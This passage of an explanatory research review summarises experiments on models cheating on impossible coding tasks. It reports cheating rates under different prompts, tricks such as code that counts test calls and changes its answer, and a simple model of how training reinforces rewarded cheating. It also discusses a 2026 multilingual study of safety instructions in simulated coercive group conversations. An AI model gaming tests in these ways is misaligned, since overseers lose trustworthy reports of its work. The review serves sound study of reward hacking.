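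They compared four prompts, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to pass them all. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to shape its code to fit the tests. In a separate experiment on larger tasks, they kept the strict prompt and let the model end the task by asking for human help. The table gives the share of impossible tasks on which each model cheated:

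| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, single-file tasks | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, single-file tasks | o3 | above 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt, larger tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt, larger tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help, larger tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for help, larger tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

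On the single-file tasks, the stricter wording reduced cheating, and the prompts made no significant difference to how well the models solved the original problems. On the larger, multi-file tasks, the stricter wording helped much less unless the models also had an approved way to stop. That option did little for Claude Opus 4.1. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

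The ban on modifying tests was worded too narrowly to prevent cheating. Some models obeyed it but cheated in other ways, for example by writing code that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer on the second call. Zhong and colleagues also made the tests read-only, which stopped models from altering them but not from using these other tricks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but worsened performance on the original tasks.

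### Why a reward can undo an instruction

A model's parameters stay fixed during use, so an instruction that makes cheating unlikely today will work as well tomorrow, even if the model sometimes cheats. But during training, every rewarded cheat makes the next one more likely under the same instruction.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a model cheats with probability p under a given prompt, earning 1 when it cheats and 0 when it doesn't. The average reward is then p. If training adjusts the log-odds of cheating, ln(p/(1 − p)), in the direction that raises the average reward, it changes them at a rate proportional to

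p(1 − p).

The rate is always positive, so p rises towards 1 under any prompt. But the rate is tiny when p is small, because the model rarely cheats and so rarely receives the reward. Compared with a model that starts at p = 10%, one that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.01% takes about 750 times as long.

If a model obeys a ban almost perfectly from the start, training may therefore end before the model discovers that cheating is rewarded. A ban that is only fairly effective delays the cheating, as in Golechha and colleagues' six runs, and the model learns to cheat despite being told not to. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* might have kept GPT-5 honest through a short period of training that rewards cheating and failed during a long one, but the experiments didn't test this because they involved no training.

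Permitting cheating, by contrast, makes it more likely at the start, so the model learns it sooner. When possible, fixing the tests is better than either forbidding or permitting cheating, because honest work then earns the reward and an instruction not to cheat no longer conflicts with it.

### Safety instructions in sixteen languages

A safety instruction might also do harm without any training. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that the same instruction reduced harm in English conversations and increased it in Japanese ones. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment. The paper covers 1,584 simulated group conversations in 16 languages.

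Each conversation had ten characters, all played by a language model, living in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, scripted events introduced sexual themes, forced intimacy, punishment for those who resisted and an order to stay silent. Fukui instructed anywhere from none to all ten of the characters to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. The instruction was in English even when the conversation was in another language.

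The main outcome was a collective pathology index:

index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech).

Each z-score shows how many standard deviations a share of the characters' utterances is above or below an average. A program counted text in brackets or asterisks as private thought and used keyword lists to find sexual content and protective speech.

Fukui first ran 150 conversations with Llama 3.3 70B and later repeated the comparison with two other models. The table shows the effect of instructing all ten characters instead of none. Effects are given as Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean the index fell.

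| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.844 | +0.771 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.210 | −0.497 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.617 | −0.144 |

The index fell in English with all three models, though Qwen's change could be due to chance. In Japanese, it rose only with Llama. That rise was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but it came from an exploratory study that Fukui hadn't registered in advance, and its plausible size ranged from almost nothing to very large. The tests of the other two models are also hard to interpret, because the instruction didn't reliably increase protective speech in either.

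All the conversations in the 16-language study used Llama. As more characters received the instruction, the index fell as intended in eight languages and showed no significant overall trend in the other eight, which included Dutch, Italian, French and Japanese. For most of those other eight, the evidence is better described as a failure to help than as a reversal.

The index gives private thoughts as much weight as sexual content, so the Japanese result with Llama is not a clear case of backfire. The difference between the two groups of languages came from private thoughts alone, while sexual content and protective speech changed by similar amounts in both. In the fully instructed Japanese conversations, 69% of the private thoughts came at the turn that introduced sexual themes. A character who thinks "(this is wrong)" at that point raises the index without making anyone worse off.

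Because the index adds its three parts together, one can also offset another, much as safe answers can offset unsafe ones when a limit applies to the average. If private thoughts rise by 2 standard deviations and protective speech by 1, the index rises by 1 even though the characters protect each other more. Something like this seems to have happened in Japanese, where the instruction raised protective speech by about 63%. Instructed characters there refused 74% of the time at the turn with forced intimacy, compared with 37% in English.

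Fukui argues that this protection was hollow, because a group can agree to support one another while the coercion continues. About 89% of protective speech in Japanese consisted of general appeals to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where characters more often defended a particular person or tried to change the procedure. The concern is reasonable, but the share of general appeals was the same with and without the instruction, so the instruction didn't cause it. The criticism is also a judgment about what the characters said, and the index doesn't measure whether the coercion succeeded.

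A second index, which Fukui calls dissociation, adds private thoughts to protective speech and subtracts sexual content. It rose with the instruction in 15 of the 16 languages, but an instruction that worked perfectly, by increasing protective speech and reducing sexual content, would also raise it. Adding the two indexes cancels everything except private thoughts, so if the number of private thoughts stays the same, any improvement on one index worsens the other.

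According to the paper, Fukui standardized each measure in the first study separately within every combination of language and number of instructed characters. That would make the average index zero in every combination and leave no effect to report, so the actual calculation must have been different. Fukui checked the keyword counts against human readings of 200 utterances, and they agreed well, but nobody compared the index with people's ratings of how harmful the conversations were.
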